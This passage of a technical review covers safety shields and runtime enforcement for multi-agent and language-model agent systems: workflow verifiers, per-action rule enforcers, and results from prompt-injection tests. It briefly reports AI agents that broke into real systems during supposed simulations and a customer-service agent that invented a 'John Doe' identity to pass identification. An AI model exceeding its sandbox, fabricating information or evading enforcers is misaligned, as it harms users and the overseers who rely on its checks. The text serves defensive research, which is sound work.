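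Anand and colleagues prove that a system that starts in its winning region will satisfy the specification, either in every run or with probability 1, depending on how the template treats chance. This is consistent with the impossibility result because the shield, like any guard that forces a move after n steps, rules out some acceptable runs, here those in which B waits longer than the limit and then crosses. But engineers can make this interference as small as they like over any fixed number of steps. For any length and any margin, they can choose γ and θ so that no acceptable history of that length loses more than the margin in probability, though B may then wait longer.

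They measured this trade-off on 383 randomly generated grids, where a robot trained to collect rewards also had to keep visiting certain cells. Raising γ made the visits more frequent but lowered the reward, and the reward fell more steeply when the required cells were far from the rewarding ones. Adding randomness to the robot's choices barely increased the visits, because the robot wandered over the whole grid.

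The proof needs a finite graph of the system's states and moves, but not the probabilities of the moves. In a cooking game with two agents, Anand and colleagues built this graph by listing every joint state. The largest version had 2.2 million states, and the shield took about an hour to compute, once, before deployment. Enforcing progress this way therefore depends on the joint model, just as computing the doomed states does, and they tested it with no more than two agents.

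Their most striking result comes from a simulated lunar lander, for which they could not build an exact graph because its state consists of eight continuous quantities. They trained the lander to touch down safely anywhere and then placed a landing pad at random. For the shield, they divided the area into a grid of 60 by 60 cells and assumed that each control action moves the lander by one cell. They ran 200 simulations of each version:

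| Version | Landed on the pad | Average steps to land there |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 10.5% | 5,868 |
| Safety shield | 31% | 8,082 |
| Shield that also enforces progress | 87% | 4,650 |

The safety shield was meant to keep the lander inside the area and stop it from landing off the pad, but it didn't steer the lander to the pad. The shield that enforces progress did, and the lander was also faster with it than without a shield.

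The 87% is an experimental result obtained with a suitably chosen γ, and Anand and colleagues acknowledge that they could not compute a provably correct shield here. The grid leaves out the lander's speed, which determines whether a lander close to an obstacle can still avoid it. If the grid were an accurate model, the theorem would guarantee that the lander always reaches the pad, but the lander missed in 26 of the 200 runs.

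## What can be guaranteed when no agent sees the whole system

A list of joint states from which a safety violation is unavoidable helps only a component that can tell which joint state the system is in, and no robot in a large warehouse can. Raju and colleagues' robots exchange plans with the neighbours they can reach by radio, and ElSayed-Aly and colleagues' regional shields receive requests from every agent inside their borders. Robots that cannot communicate rely on rules their engineers fixed beforehand and on what each robot observes.

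### Why there is no general method

Ordinary model checking of finished programs works even when no agent sees the whole system, because the checker can search every joint state of the model, including details the agents cannot observe. Partial information makes the problem harder when a tool has to generate the programs or shields, or work out what the agents could achieve together. The tool must then find strategies in which each agent acts the same way in any two situations it cannot tell apart.

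*Hierarchical Information and the Synthesis of Distributed Strategies* (Berwanger, Mathew and van den Bogaard, 2015) traces the main negative result to Peterson and Reif, who showed in 1979 that the problem is undecidable for two players facing an unpredictable environment, meaning that no algorithm can always tell whether the players have a winning pair of strategies. Pnueli and Rosner proved a similar result for distributed programs in 1990. *Distributed Synthesis for Parameterized Temporal Logics* (2017) reports that their result holds even for two processes with different inputs. Finkbeiner and Schewe later showed that synthesis is decidable exactly when the system has no information fork, which is a pair of processes that each receive information hidden from the other. Two robots form an information fork if each has a private sensor and neither can share its readings with the other.

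Checking strategic ability runs into the same obstacle when agents see part of the state and remember everything. Dima and Ţiplea (2011), in *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable*, gave the first published proof, for the formula

⟨⟨1, 2⟩⟩ G ok

which means that agents 1 and 2 can together keep the system in "ok" states for ever, whatever agent 3 does. This is a safety property, like the one at the crossing, so limiting the question to safety does not make it decidable.

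The proof makes the two agents simulate a Turing machine, an idealized computer with an unlimited tape. Agent 3's choices place each run either at one square of the tape or at the gap between two squares. Agent 1 cannot tell a square from the gap to its right, and agent 2 cannot tell that gap from the next square. Suppose the machine is reading a certain square and is about to move right:

1. In the run at that square, agent 1 has to announce the move, because any other action leads to an error.
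2. In the run at the gap to the right, agent 1 has observed exactly the same things, so it announces the move there too.
3. The announcement puts agent 2 in a position where it must repeat the move to avoid an error.
4. In the run at the next square, agent 2 has observed the same things as in the gap, so it repeats the move there, and that square now records that the machine has arrived.

Since the agents do not know which run they are in, they can avoid errors only by simulating the whole machine correctly. They can do this forever exactly when the machine never halts. An algorithm for checking such formulas would therefore decide whether any given program halts, which is impossible.

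Memory matters here because it lets the agents distinguish more and more runs. An agent without memory has only finitely many strategies in a finite model, so a tool could in principle try them all. Berthon, Maubert and Murano (2018) note in *Decidability results for ATL\*, with imperfect information and perfect recall* that most studies have either dropped memory or changed the meaning of the formulas.

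### Cases that algorithms can solve

The best-known exception is a team whose members can be ranked so that each has all the information of those below it. For example, robot A might receive the pictures from a camera above the crossing as well as everything that B's sensors detect. A tool can first solve the problem as if A chose both robots' moves, and then discard the solutions that B could not carry out with its own information. For n agents the computation takes n-fold exponential time, which Peterson and Reif showed is unavoidable.

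Berwanger and colleagues proved that the problem remains decidable if the ranking changes during the run. It also remains decidable if the ranking lapses for a while, as long as it always returns and all the agents can observe whatever the goal depends on. Berthon and colleagues extended the decidable cases to ATL*, including teams with a fixed ranking.

*Distributed synthesis for acyclic architectures* (2014) gives a synthesis algorithm for systems whose communication links form a tree, provided that each process has its own separate requirement. Every process may receive inputs from outside, whereas Pnueli and Rosner's setting allows this only at the two ends of a pipeline. The algorithm takes exponential time for one server whose clients do not communicate with each other, and each further level of the tree adds another exponential.

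*Symmetric Synthesis* (2017) shows that requiring all processes to run the same program makes synthesis undecidable even for some systems without an information fork.

Engineers can also use bounded synthesis, which searches only for programs up to a certain size. It works for any network and suits problems with small solutions, but if it finds nothing, a larger program might still exist.

### What separate masks cost at the crossing

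Separate masks at the crossing always exclude at least one safe joint action, and masks that must be safe against any choice by the other robot leave only (wait, wait). Adalat and colleagues recover some of the lost actions through promises. If one robot promises to wait, the other's mask can contain "go":

| Arrangement | A's mask | B's mask | Possible joint actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central shield | None | None | (go, wait), (wait, go), (wait, wait) |
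| Each mask safe against any choice by the other robot | wait | wait | (wait, wait) |
| B promises to wait | go, wait | wait | (go, wait), (wait, wait) |
| A promises to wait | wait | go, wait | (wait, go), (wait, wait) |

The robots can take turns by using the third row on odd steps and the fourth on even ones, but then both have to know which step it is.

### Splitting a central shield

Melcer, Amato and Tripakis (2022), in *Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, divide a central shield into local ones that need no communication. Every combination of actions that the local shields allow must be safe, and each agent must be able to work out the shield's next state without seeing what the others did.

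The second condition can fail even when the actions are harmless. Suppose several agents each control a valve and can observe the flow of water but not the positions of the other valves. If no water flows through another agent's valve, that valve may be closed, or it may be open but dry at that moment. If the central shield distinguishes between these cases, the agents cannot tell which state the shield should be in.

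For each state of the central shield, the algorithm picks one safe joint action, then tries to add individual actions one at a time. At the crossing it might proceed like this:

1. It starts with (wait, wait), so each mask contains only "wait".
2. It tries adding "go" to A's mask. This would add the joint action (go, wait), which is safe, so it keeps the change.
3. It tries adding "go" to B's mask. This would add (wait, go) and (go, go), so it rejects the change.

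A now has the right of way. If the algorithm had started with (wait, go), B would have the right of way. The algorithm checks at every addition that the agents could still identify the shield's next state. The result is always at least as safe as the central shield and always leaves each agent at least one allowed action.

Melcer and colleagues tested the method on the four maps that ElSayed-Aly and colleagues had used, with two agents that have five actions each. On average, the central shield allowed 23.30 of the 25 joint actions, and the local shields allowed 22.07. These averages cover all the shield's states, including many where the agents are probably too far apart to collide, so they do not show how much freedom the agents lose when they are close together.

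Neither the central shield nor the local shields allowed any violations. Without a shield, the agents committed about 12 violations in 100 test episodes on the ISR map. With fixed starting positions, average returns under local shields were within four points of those under the central shield on three maps. On the fourth, Pentagon, they were seven points lower, though the results varied widely.

In another test, the agents had momentum but could observe only their relative positions, so the shields inferred speed from successive positions. From random starting points, agents without a shield committed about 116 violations in 100 episodes. Their average reward was 33.2, compared with 70.8 under the central shield and 80.5 under local ones. Melcer and colleagues later suggested that local shields can do so well because they depend only on what the agent sees, whereas a central shield sometimes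 blocks an action for reasons the agent cannot observe, which makes learning harder.

Splitting the shield took under 30 seconds, but the method first needs a central shield, so it still faces state explosion. Even with two agents, the shield for the maps had 71,130 states before duplicates were removed. The researchers also say they wrote several versions of their environment models, each with "subtle but serious bugs", before they had accurate ones. A local shield built from a wrong model would reproduce the mistake.

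### When agents observe different things

The 2022 method assumes that all the agents observe the same safety-relevant information. *Shield Decomposition for Safe Reinforcement Learning in General Partially Observable Multi-Agent Environments* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2024) drops this assumption. Its algorithm always finishes, but because the general problem is undecidable, it sometimes reports failure even though a shield exists.

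An agent that cannot tell several states apart may take only actions that are allowed in all of them, and there may be none. Suppose two agents must choose the same action in one state and opposite actions in another, and only agent 1 can tell the states apart. If the tool gives agent 1 the same action in both states, agent 2 would have to act differently in each, which it cannot do. If the tool fixes agent 2's action instead, agent 1 can match it in the first state and choose the opposite in the second. The tool therefore has to choose the allowed actions for all the states together. Melcer and colleagues turn this choice into a large logical formula and pass it to a SAT solver, a program that searches for values that make such a formula true.

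The hardest test had two agents that had to move at every step and could see only adjacent cells. Each carried a flashlight that revealed the other agent up to five cells away for one step and then had to recharge. The earlier method and a simpler version of the new one both failed to produce a shield. The solver found one, and the researchers also tried a version that remembers one previous step. On a 6 by 6 grid, average rewards were:

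| Recharge time | Local shields, no memory | Local shields, one step of memory | Central shield | No shield (violations per 100 episodes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 65.4 | 74.9 | 84.7 | 83.4 (7.2) |
| 4 | 53.1 | 68.5 | 83.7 | 82.7 (5.1) |
| 5 | −20.6 | 56.0 | 81.6 | 83.5 (5.2) |
| 6 | −23.8 | 30.0 | 76.9 | 83.5 (5.5) |

Enforcing safety reduced the agents' reward more the longer they went without seeing each other, and one step of memory recovered much of the loss. On a 10 by 10 grid, agents earned more reward under local shields with memory than under the central shield, but the central shield's results varied so much from run to run that the comparison is uncertain.

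*Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Yang and Yoshida, 2026) makes more use of memory. An engineer describes which joint states are acceptable at each stage of a run. A tool compiles the description into a global machine that filters joint actions, and then into a local machine for each agent. Each local machine tracks all the states the global machine could be in, given the agent's observations, and allows only actions acceptable in all of them.

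In one example, two agents on a small grid are blind, so their observations never change and a shield without memory cannot help them. Each agent's local machine can still count steps, so the engineer specifies a sequence of three safe joint states, which the agents follow to their targets. The turn-taking programs at the crossing use the same idea.

Yang and Yoshida also measured how much observation helps when there is no prepared sequence. The agents moved at random among their permitted actions on a 4 by 4 grid with nine obstacles. No run with a shield ended in a collision, but sometimes a shield could not offer any action that was certain to be safe:

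| Agents | How far each can see | All reached their targets | Shield had no safe action to offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 cells | 92.9% | 0% |
| 2 | 1 cell | 90.6% | 0% |
| 2 | Nothing | 29.5% | 32.5% |
| 3 | 2 cells | 53.3% | 2.2% |
| 3 | 1 cell | 25.6% | 41.4% |

The last column matters as much as the absence of collisions, because a real robot still has to do something when its shield permits no action. A more cautious shield always permitted some action, but it mostly kept the agents in place, and at most 5.5% of its runs on this grid succeeded. Without a shield, collisions occurred in 72.7% of runs with two agents and 96.9% of runs with three.

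### Promises in a fixed order

Local shields can allow more actions if each agent can rely on what the others will do. In *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling use a platoon of cars following a front car that the engineers don't control. Each following car must stay less than 200 metres behind the car ahead without hitting it. It observes its own speed, the speed of the car ahead and the distance between them.

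No local shield exists for car 2 if it has to allow for anything car 1 might do. Car 1 could hit car 2 from behind and bring both to a halt, leaving car 2 unable to control its distance from car 3. The solution is for car 2 to assume that car 1 will never hit it. Car 1's shield can guarantee this without relying on any other car, because no car is behind it. Car 3 relies on car 2 in the same way, and so on up the line.

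This is assume-guarantee reasoning, in which each component's guarantee holds if the others keep theirs. Brorholt and colleagues allow an agent to rely only on agents earlier in the order, so no guarantee depends on itself. Once the shields are in place, the cars do not need to communicate.

Computing a central shield for three cars, two of them controlled, was less than 3% complete after 12 hours. When the researchers reduced the maximum distance from 200 to 50 metres, the central shield took 78 minutes and local shields took 3 seconds. At 200 metres, one local shield took 6.5 seconds, and the researchers could reuse it across a ten-car platoon because all the cars have the same task.

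In a simulated chemical plant with ten production units, the dependencies were less regular. Unit 9 has to supply a consumer without running empty, and its outside provider alone cannot supply enough. Its shield therefore has to assume that the units supplying it will not run empty either, and their shields rely on units further upstream. The local shields took less than a second to compute, while computing a central one was infeasible.

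Brorholt and colleagues wrote the guarantees by hand and call finding them "an art". The method also requires that the cars' guarantees can be put in order. If the platoon drove in a closed ring, no car's guarantee could come first, because every car would have another behind it.

### Certifying all the promises together

Letting agents' guarantees depend on one another in a circle is risky. Suppose engineers prove that agent A meets its guarantee if agent B does, and that B meets its guarantee if A does. Both statements are still true if A and B violate their guarantees at the same moment, so they don't prove that the system is safe.

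Adalat and colleagues avoid this by checking a complete contract, with one promise per agent, in a single computation. They first check that the promises together imply the safety specification. They then combine the model of the environment with one automaton per promise, which records whether the agent has broken it. They solve a safety game on the result much as they would for a central shield, except that the shield loses as soon as any agent breaks its promise and must use a separate mask for each agent. A state survives only if some set of masks allows each agent at least one action and ensures that every combination of allowed actions leads to another surviving state. If the initial state survives, the contract is certified.

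The argument avoids circularity by induction over time. At the start, no agent has broken a promise. If all agents have kept their promises so far, every action the masks allow keeps them for one more step. Each agent therefore relies only on promises that the others have kept up to that point. Each agent must also be able to compute its own mask from its observations and the identity of the current contract.

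A tool tests many contracts before training and certifies those that pass. While the agents learn, a selection algorithm tries the certified contracts, switching only between episodes, and favours those that bring the team more reward. Adalat and colleagues prove that the best safe behaviour remains available if some certified contract allows it, but they do not prove that the agents will learn it.

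One study compared 15 variants of learning algorithms, with and without shields, in six environments. In three of the environments, no set of separate masks could enforce the rule without promises between agents. One of these is Pressure Plate, in which two agents hold doors open by standing on plates while a third runs through to a goal. The rule is that the runner must always have a way back until someone reaches the goal. The runner can therefore enter a doorway only once the others promise to stay on their plates.

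| Environment | Rule | Can separate masks enforce it without promises? | Contracts tried | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car Platoon | Keep a safe gap | Yes | 12,001 | 22 |
| Level-Based Foraging | No failed attempts to pick up food | Yes | 4,097 | 390 |
| Flatland | Trains never deadlock | Yes | 4,097 | 337 |
| Connector | Keep reserved routes clear | No | 4,097 | 81 |
| RWARE | Make way for robots carrying requested shelves | No | 1,369 | 16 |
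| Pressure Plate | Runner can always get back | No | 2 | 1 |

The agents have less choice than the number of certified contracts suggests. In each environment, at most two of the contracts the tool kept were stricter than the original rule, and in RWARE none were. Where separate masks could already enforce the rule, contracts raised the team's reward close to that of a single learner controlling all the agents behind a central shield.

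The experiments involved only two or three controlled agents. Certification uses the joint state of the environment and the state of every promise, so it faces the same growth as a central shield. Brorholt and colleagues' ordered method avoids this growth. Agents with contracts took about as long to train as agents with ordinary shields, but these times exclude certification. The search also needed a suitable vocabulary. In RWARE, for example, the researchers supplied a condition for whether a robot had made way for another, and the tool built promises from it.

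### Monitors that have to share information

Monitors are also limited when each observes only part of the system. Ferrando, Ancona and Mascardi (2017), in *Decentralizing MAS Monitoring with DecAMon*, ask which agents must share a monitor for a group of monitors to detect exactly the violations that a single central monitor would.

Suppose the rules require that either Alice asks Dave for a meeting or Carol asks Bob, but not both. If each agent has its own monitor and Alice and Carol both send their requests, each monitor sees at most one legal request, so none detects the violation. A single monitor watching both Alice and Carol would detect it. So would one watching Alice and Bob, Dave and Carol, or Dave and Bob, because each pair includes one agent from each conversation.

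The DecAMon algorithm finds pairs of events that have no agent in common and either exclude each other or must happen in a certain order. For each such pair, it puts an agent from one event and an agent from the other under the same monitor. If an agent takes part in both events, that agent's own monitor is enough. Depending on the protocol, the algorithm produces anything from one monitor per agent to one for the whole system.

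The two "go" actions at the crossing exclude each other and have no robot in common, so by the same reasoning one monitor has to observe both robots. DecAMon's monitors only detect violations, but the results show how much information must be brought together even for detection. Local shields can work with less information because they also forbid some safe joint actions.

### When an agent breaks its promise or joins from outside

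Melcer and colleagues' 2024 method assumes that all agents follow the same protocol, and Adalat and colleagues' safety theorem applies only while every agent stays within its mask. A robot can violate these conditions if its shield is faulty or missing, or if it moves differently from the model. A badly trained program does not violate them, because the robot's shield blocks the forbidden action.

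The most restrictive masks protect best against a robot that goes when it should wait. If both robots may only wait and B goes anyway, the joint action is (wait, go) and they don't collide. If A goes because B has promised to wait, the same breach can cause a collision. Restrictive masks therefore offer some protection, but they exclude more joint actions.

If promises are made in a fixed order and each guarantee depends only on earlier ones, a breach leaves the earlier guarantees intact. For example, if car 5 breaks its promise, cars 1 to 4 can still keep theirs. If the tool certified the contract as a whole, the proof no longer holds for any agent after a breach, because the tool checked each mask only against actions that the other masks allow.

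Robots can also break a contract by mistake when it changes. Suppose the contract changes from B always waiting to A always waiting, but only B learns of the change. Both robots may then go. In Adalat and colleagues' work, the agents agree between episodes on which contract is active, and the guarantee depends on that agreement.

Engineers can model an outsider as part of the environment. In the platoon, for example, the shields allow for anything the front car might do within its limits on speed and acceleration. This works because a car can keep enough distance to react. At the crossing, however, a visitor's cart that might enter at any moment would leave A waiting forever. Alternatively, the outsider can carry its own shield. A new car could join the back of the platoon with a copy of the existing shield, and nobody would need to compute another.

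A monitor could also watch for breaches and, after the first one, switch the remaining robots to masks that rely on no promises. This cannot prevent a collision caused by the first breach. The switch also works only if the new masks can keep the system safe starting from its current state, which may be impossible if a heavy robot is already rolling towards the cell.

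## Agents built on language models

An agent built on a large language model reads text, such as a user's request or a web page, and writes text. A surrounding program turns some of that text into tool calls, such as database queries or payments. Nobody has a transition model of such an agent, because its next step depends on everything it has read so far and it usually works out its plan as it goes. A shield doesn't need a model of the agent, but it does need a model of the agent's environment, and there is no compact model of the web or of a company's files.

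The software around the language model can still be analyzed. Many agents run inside a workflow, a program that fixes which steps may follow which, and a verifier can check that program before deployment. An agent affects the world only through the program that carries out its tool calls and delivers its messages, so an enforcer in that program can inspect each call or message before it takes effect.

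### Checking the workflow before it runs

Xavier, Jolly and colleagues (2026), in *Agentproof*, describe a tool that checks workflows. In their example, a workflow classifies incoming emails, sends urgent and normal ones down different branches, drafts replies and sends them. A developer adds a drafting step to the normal branch and forgets to connect it to the sending step. Agentproof finds the mistake as follows:

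1. It reads the workflow from code written in one of four common frameworks and builds a graph. Each node has a type, such as a call to the language model, a tool, a router or a human decision.
2. It runs six checks on the graph. They look for dead ends, exits that the workflow can never reach, loops with no way out, routers whose branches have no conditions, tool steps that do not declare their tools, and workflows without a human step.
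3. It returns a path to each fault it finds. Here the path runs from the start through the classifier, the router and the normal branch to the drafting step, where it stops.

A stricter check tests whether a person approves every payment. The tool deletes all human steps from the graph and searches again from the start. If it can still reach the payment step, some path avoids approval. Agentproof also turns each rule about the order of steps into an automaton and combines it with the graph, much as a synthesis tool combines a specification with a model of the robots.

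The search assumes that the language model might take any branch at any time, so a proof holds whatever the model writes, but the search can raise false alarms about paths that the model would never take. It is fast because the graph contains steps and not the contents of emails. Checking the structure of a graph with 5,000 nodes took about 105 milliseconds, although the 18 workflows that Xavier and colleagues tested had only 5 to 12 nodes. The tool found structural faults in five of the workflows and reported that ten had no human step, though a few of those ten arguably did not need one. Because Xavier and colleagues wrote the workflows themselves and put faults in some of them, these counts are weak evidence of how common such faults are in real workflows.

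A proof about the graph shows that a human step lies on the path, but not that the person reads what they approve. In one framework, the verification tool recognizes human steps by looking for "human" in their names. If an agent is one language model that may call any of ten tools in any order, the graph permits almost every sequence, so a verification tool could prove few rules about order.

*Lean4Agent* (2026) models individual steps in more detail, giving each one conditions that must hold before it and conditions that should hold after it. The tool checks that every step's requirements follow from what earlier steps established. This proves that the steps fit together, assuming each language-model step brings about the conditions that should hold after it.

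### Checking each action before it happens

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a language for writing rules that a program enforces while an agent runs. Each rule has a trigger, a check and a response. For example, when an agent is about to transfer money, the program checks whether the recipient is a family member and, if not, makes the agent ask the user first. Other responses are to end the task, carry out a prescribed action, or tell the language model which rule it has violated and let it plan again.

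In one test, a simulated household robot was told to fill a mug with water and pour it onto a laptop. The language model planned five steps: find the mug, fill it, pick it up, find the laptop and pour. A rule triggered by pouring compares the target with a list of things that are allowed to get wet, such as houseplants. The laptop was not on the list, so the rule ended the task before the robot poured. The robot was already next to the laptop with a full mug. That was harmless here, but a rule that checks only the next action has the same weakness as a guard with a one-step window.

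Without the rules, the robot carried out as many as 79% of the hazardous tasks in one category. With them, it carried out none in any of the ten categories, while its success on safe tasks fell from 58.62% to 54.26%. In a second test, an agent that writes code tried to run 422 programs in response to risky instructions, and the rules flagged 333. The rate was 91% (333 of 364) after excluding two categories of risk in which the agent's code did not contain the fault that the instructions asked for. The researchers then acted as the user and let 58 of the flagged programs run because they were harmless.

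These results are good, but Wang, Poskitt and Sun wrote the rules from the risk descriptions in the test sets, so the tests are weaker evidence about hazards that nobody has described. They report an overhead of milliseconds, though asking a person or calling the language model again takes much longer.

A sequence of actions can break a rule even when each action is permissible on its own. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that plans medical evacuation flights. The agent requests the protective medical marking for an aircraft, plans a route across the front line, and amends the cargo record so that only a free-text note mentions ammunition. Then it orders the aircraft to cross. A medical aircraft that carries ammunition loses its protection, so crossing under the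 marking is a violation.

To detect this violation, a monitor needs a record of the marking, the position of the front line and the text of the note. Kekatos and colleagues use a separate monitor for each kind of evidence and combine the verdicts. Before each tool call takes effect, their enforcer applies it to a copy of its model of the world and allows the real call only if the result is acceptable. In simulation, a planner that ignored the rules violated them in most missions without the enforcer and in none with it. Kekatos and colleagues count AgentSpec among the tools that cannot detect such violations. AgentSpec's formal definition does allow a check to use the whole history of the run, but someone has to write a rule that does so.

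An enforcer of this kind works only if every action passes through it, a condition Schneider also set. Kekatos and colleagues found that the guarantee fails if the agent has tools the monitor does not cover, or if someone can forge the evidence it reads. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic described cybersecurity tests in which its models broke into real systems because a supposed simulation was connected to the internet.

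### A policy proved in advance

Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, apply the idea of verifying only the enforcer. Suppose a company wants its agent to send emails only to company addresses. Before deployment, VeriGuard does the following:

1. A language model writes a short Python function that allows or forbids an email, together with formal conditions that the function must satisfy.
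2. The system lists ambiguities in the request, such as whether contractors count as company staff, and asks the user to resolve them. If no user is available, it picks the most plausible reading.
3. It generates tests and has the language model repair the function until it passes them.
4. Nagini, a verifier for Python programs, tries to prove that the function satisfies the conditions. If it fails, the error goes back to the language model for another attempt.

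At runtime, a language model extracts the information that the function needs, here the list of recipients, from the agent's proposed action, and the function decides whether to allow the action. The proof covers the function, but not the extraction or whether the formal conditions match what the company wanted. The instructions that Miculicich and colleagues give their language model include a sample that shows how extraction can go wrong. The text is a request to email one address and a person named Dona, and the extracted list contains an address for Dona that appears nowhere in the text. If Dona's real address were outside the company, a correct function would approve the email based on a guessed address.

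Miculicich and colleagues tested the system against attacks that plant malicious instructions in an agent's input, its tools' results or its memory. They also compared different responses to a forbidden action. These are the averages for agents based on the model Gemini 2.5 Flash:

| Response to a forbidden action | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.9% | 42.1% |
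| End the whole task | 0% | 0% |
| Block the action | 0% | 38.1% |
| Stop only the offending tool call | 0% | 44.6% |
| Explain the violation and ask for a new plan | 11.9% | 62.1% |
| Ask for a new plan and also stop the offending call | 0% | 63.3% |

Without any attack, the agents completed 61.7% of their tasks, so the last response did not reduce task completion on average. Asking for a new plan was not enough on its own because the agent could still take the unsafe action.

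The benchmark does not show how much the formal proof contributed. A simpler defence, which asked a language model whether each action complied with the policy, also stopped every attack, though agents using it completed only 40.2% of their tasks. When Miculicich and colleagues added VeriGuard's components one at a time, successful attacks fell to zero before they added the proof. A proof matters more for inputs that no benchmark contains, provided it proves the right conditions.

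### Translating requirements into formal rules

Specifying the right safety conditions may be the hardest part of keeping language-model agents safe. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies published since 2022 on specifying, verifying and enforcing the safety of these agents, and identifies specification as the bottleneck.

The Planetarium benchmark tests how well language models translate descriptions of planning tasks into the Planning Domain Definition Language, which is used to give planning programs a starting situation and goal. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, produced valid syntax in 96.1% of cases, but only 24.8% of its translations had the right meaning when a program compared them with reference versions. The best fine-tuned model got 34.2% right. Current models are much stronger and would probably do better. A verifier takes the specification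 as given, so it cannot catch these errors and may correctly prove that a plan satisfies the wrong rule.

Experts can make such mistakes too. One of Agentproof's sample rules, meant to ensure that someone approves software deployments, is

deploy → F approve

where F means "eventually". As Xavier and colleagues define it, approval must follow each deployment before the next one. The rule therefore accepts a deployment that nobody has approved in advance. As with any liveness requirement, no monitor could ever report a violation by an agent that deploys once and never gets approval. The check that deletes the human steps is closer to what the approval requirement means.

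Language models can also write AgentSpec's rules. In the household test, 95.56% of the actions flagged by rules that OpenAI's o1 wrote were hazardous, but the rules caught only 70.96% of the hazards. A person reviewing these rules would find few false alarms but might not notice the hazards they miss.

### What happens after an intervention

An agent whose action is blocked still has to find another way to complete the task. Dantas and colleagues compare several approaches to this problem.

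*ProbGuard* (2025) tries to intervene before the agent reaches the unsafe action. It records many runs, groups similar situations together and estimates how often one kind of situation leads to another. These estimates form a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of the next situation depends only on the current one. Suppose 40 of 100 recorded robots that stood next to the laptop with a full mug went on to pour. The enforcer could then intervene when the robot picks up the mug, if the risk is too high. In a sense, the method learns the missing transition model from data. In one study of household agents, it reduced unsafe behaviour by 65.37%, and the agents still completed 80.4% of their tasks. The estimates describe the agents that produced the recordings, so engineers would have to check them again after replacing the language model.

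Dantas and colleagues give most prominence to a less encouraging result from a study of customer-service agents. They report that the enforcer stopped 94% of unsafe actions, but that in most settings the agents completed under 5% of their tasks both correctly and safely. The original study, *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), supports a narrower conclusion.

Sah and colleagues used τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent helps simulated airline and retail customers by reading and changing database records. An agent succeeds if the database ends up in the correct state. They also checked whether the agent changed records before verifying the customer's identity, carried out an irreversible transaction without explicit confirmation, or used made-up information, such as an invented customer number. They counted a success as unsafe if it involved even one of these violations.

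They compared an agent that acted directly with two versions in which the same language model also planned each step and checked each proposed action. In one of these, the instructions for the checking role included the company's safety rules. If this verifier rejected an action, the agent could revise it up to three times, after which the system carried out the last proposal anyway. The experiment used two small open models, with 20 billion and 9 billion parameters, and 2,970 runs in total. The results without a verifier and with the one that had the safety rules were:

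| Model and domain | Completed, no verifier | Completed, with verifier | Completed safely, no verifier | Completed safely, with verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 23.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 21.5% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 25.3% | 0.7% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 5.5% | 2.6% | 2.9% |

Safe success was close to zero even without the verifier. One claim that Dantas and colleagues grade is that enforcement reduces safe success, but in these results safe success stayed the same or rose slightly. Overall success hardly changed. The measurable drawback was extra computation, since agents with a verifier used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens, the units of text that a language model processes.

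The verifier stopped 94% of the rule-breaking proposals that one model, GPT-OSS-20B, made on the retail tasks. In the same domain, 93.7% of that model's runs contained made-up information, which is hard to reconcile with the 94% unless that figure leaves out most of these inventions. In one run without a verifier, a customer declined to give personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, and the database accepted this as identification. The verifier would not have prevented this, because its instructions were to always approve tools that search for a customer. Much of what went wrong therefore came from a gap in the rules rather than a failure to enforce them.

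The rule that let a proposal through after three rejections mattered little. Only 28 of the 1,980 runs with a verifier reached that limit, and counting them as failures would have changed only one run's result. A bigger problem was that agents rarely recovered from a rejection. After the verifier with the safety rules intervened, agents completed about 21% to 24% of airline tasks and 6% to 17% of retail tasks, though some of these tasks may have been hard to complete anyway.

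Sah and colleagues propose checking that every identifier an agent uses has already appeared in the session, a check the call for John Doe would fail. An enforcer could do this without a language model by keeping a list of the identifiers that have appeared, just as a security automaton records whether a program has read a file.

Other agents recover better when enforcement blocks an action. Dantas and colleagues describe Agent-C, which checks rules while the language model is still writing a tool call and steers the model towards a call that complies. With GPT-5, compliance rose from 83.7% to 100% and task success from 66.1% to 70.6%. In Kekatos and colleagues' simulations, four out of five runs in which the enforcer refused an action still ended in an acceptable outcome. Whether enforcement reduces task success therefore seems to depend on how well the agent can plan again and how much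 the enforcer helps it.

Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of this evidence using GRADE, a method from medicine. Seven of their nine main claims get the lowest rating, Very Low, meaning the true figure is likely to differ substantially from the reported one. These include the translation figures, the result from Sah and colleagues, Agentproof's speed and the perfect compliance reported for AgentSpec and Agent-C. Most of the seven rest on a single study in a narrow domain. The other two claims, rated Moderate, are that none of 16 agents scored above 60% on a broad safety benchmark and that language models translate requirements into temporal logic with correct syntax more than 90% of the time.

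### Deciding on news from other agents

When several language-model agents work together, each makes decisions using messages that may be out of date. *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (Bollig, 2026) describes a team that reviews software changes. A test agent runs the tests, a security agent looks for vulnerabilities, and a committer decides whether to merge a new version. The committer may merge only if the tests and the security check have both passed, no later failure of either is known, and both results concern the version now under consideration.

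The order of events might be:

| Event | Latest test status known to the committer |
|---|---|
| 1. The test agent starts on version 7 | None |
| 2. The tests pass, and the test agent sends a report | None |
| 3. The report arrives | Passed |
| 4. A further test fails, and the test agent sends a second report | Passed |
| 5. The committer receives a proposal to merge version 7 and decides | Passed |
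| 6. The second report arrives | Failed |

A monitor with a complete log would block the merge at event 5. The committer has no such log, and Bollig's logic refers only to the committer's causal past, which consists of its own earlier events and everything it has learned from messages, directly or through other agents. Given only that past, the rule holds at event 5, so the committer merges.

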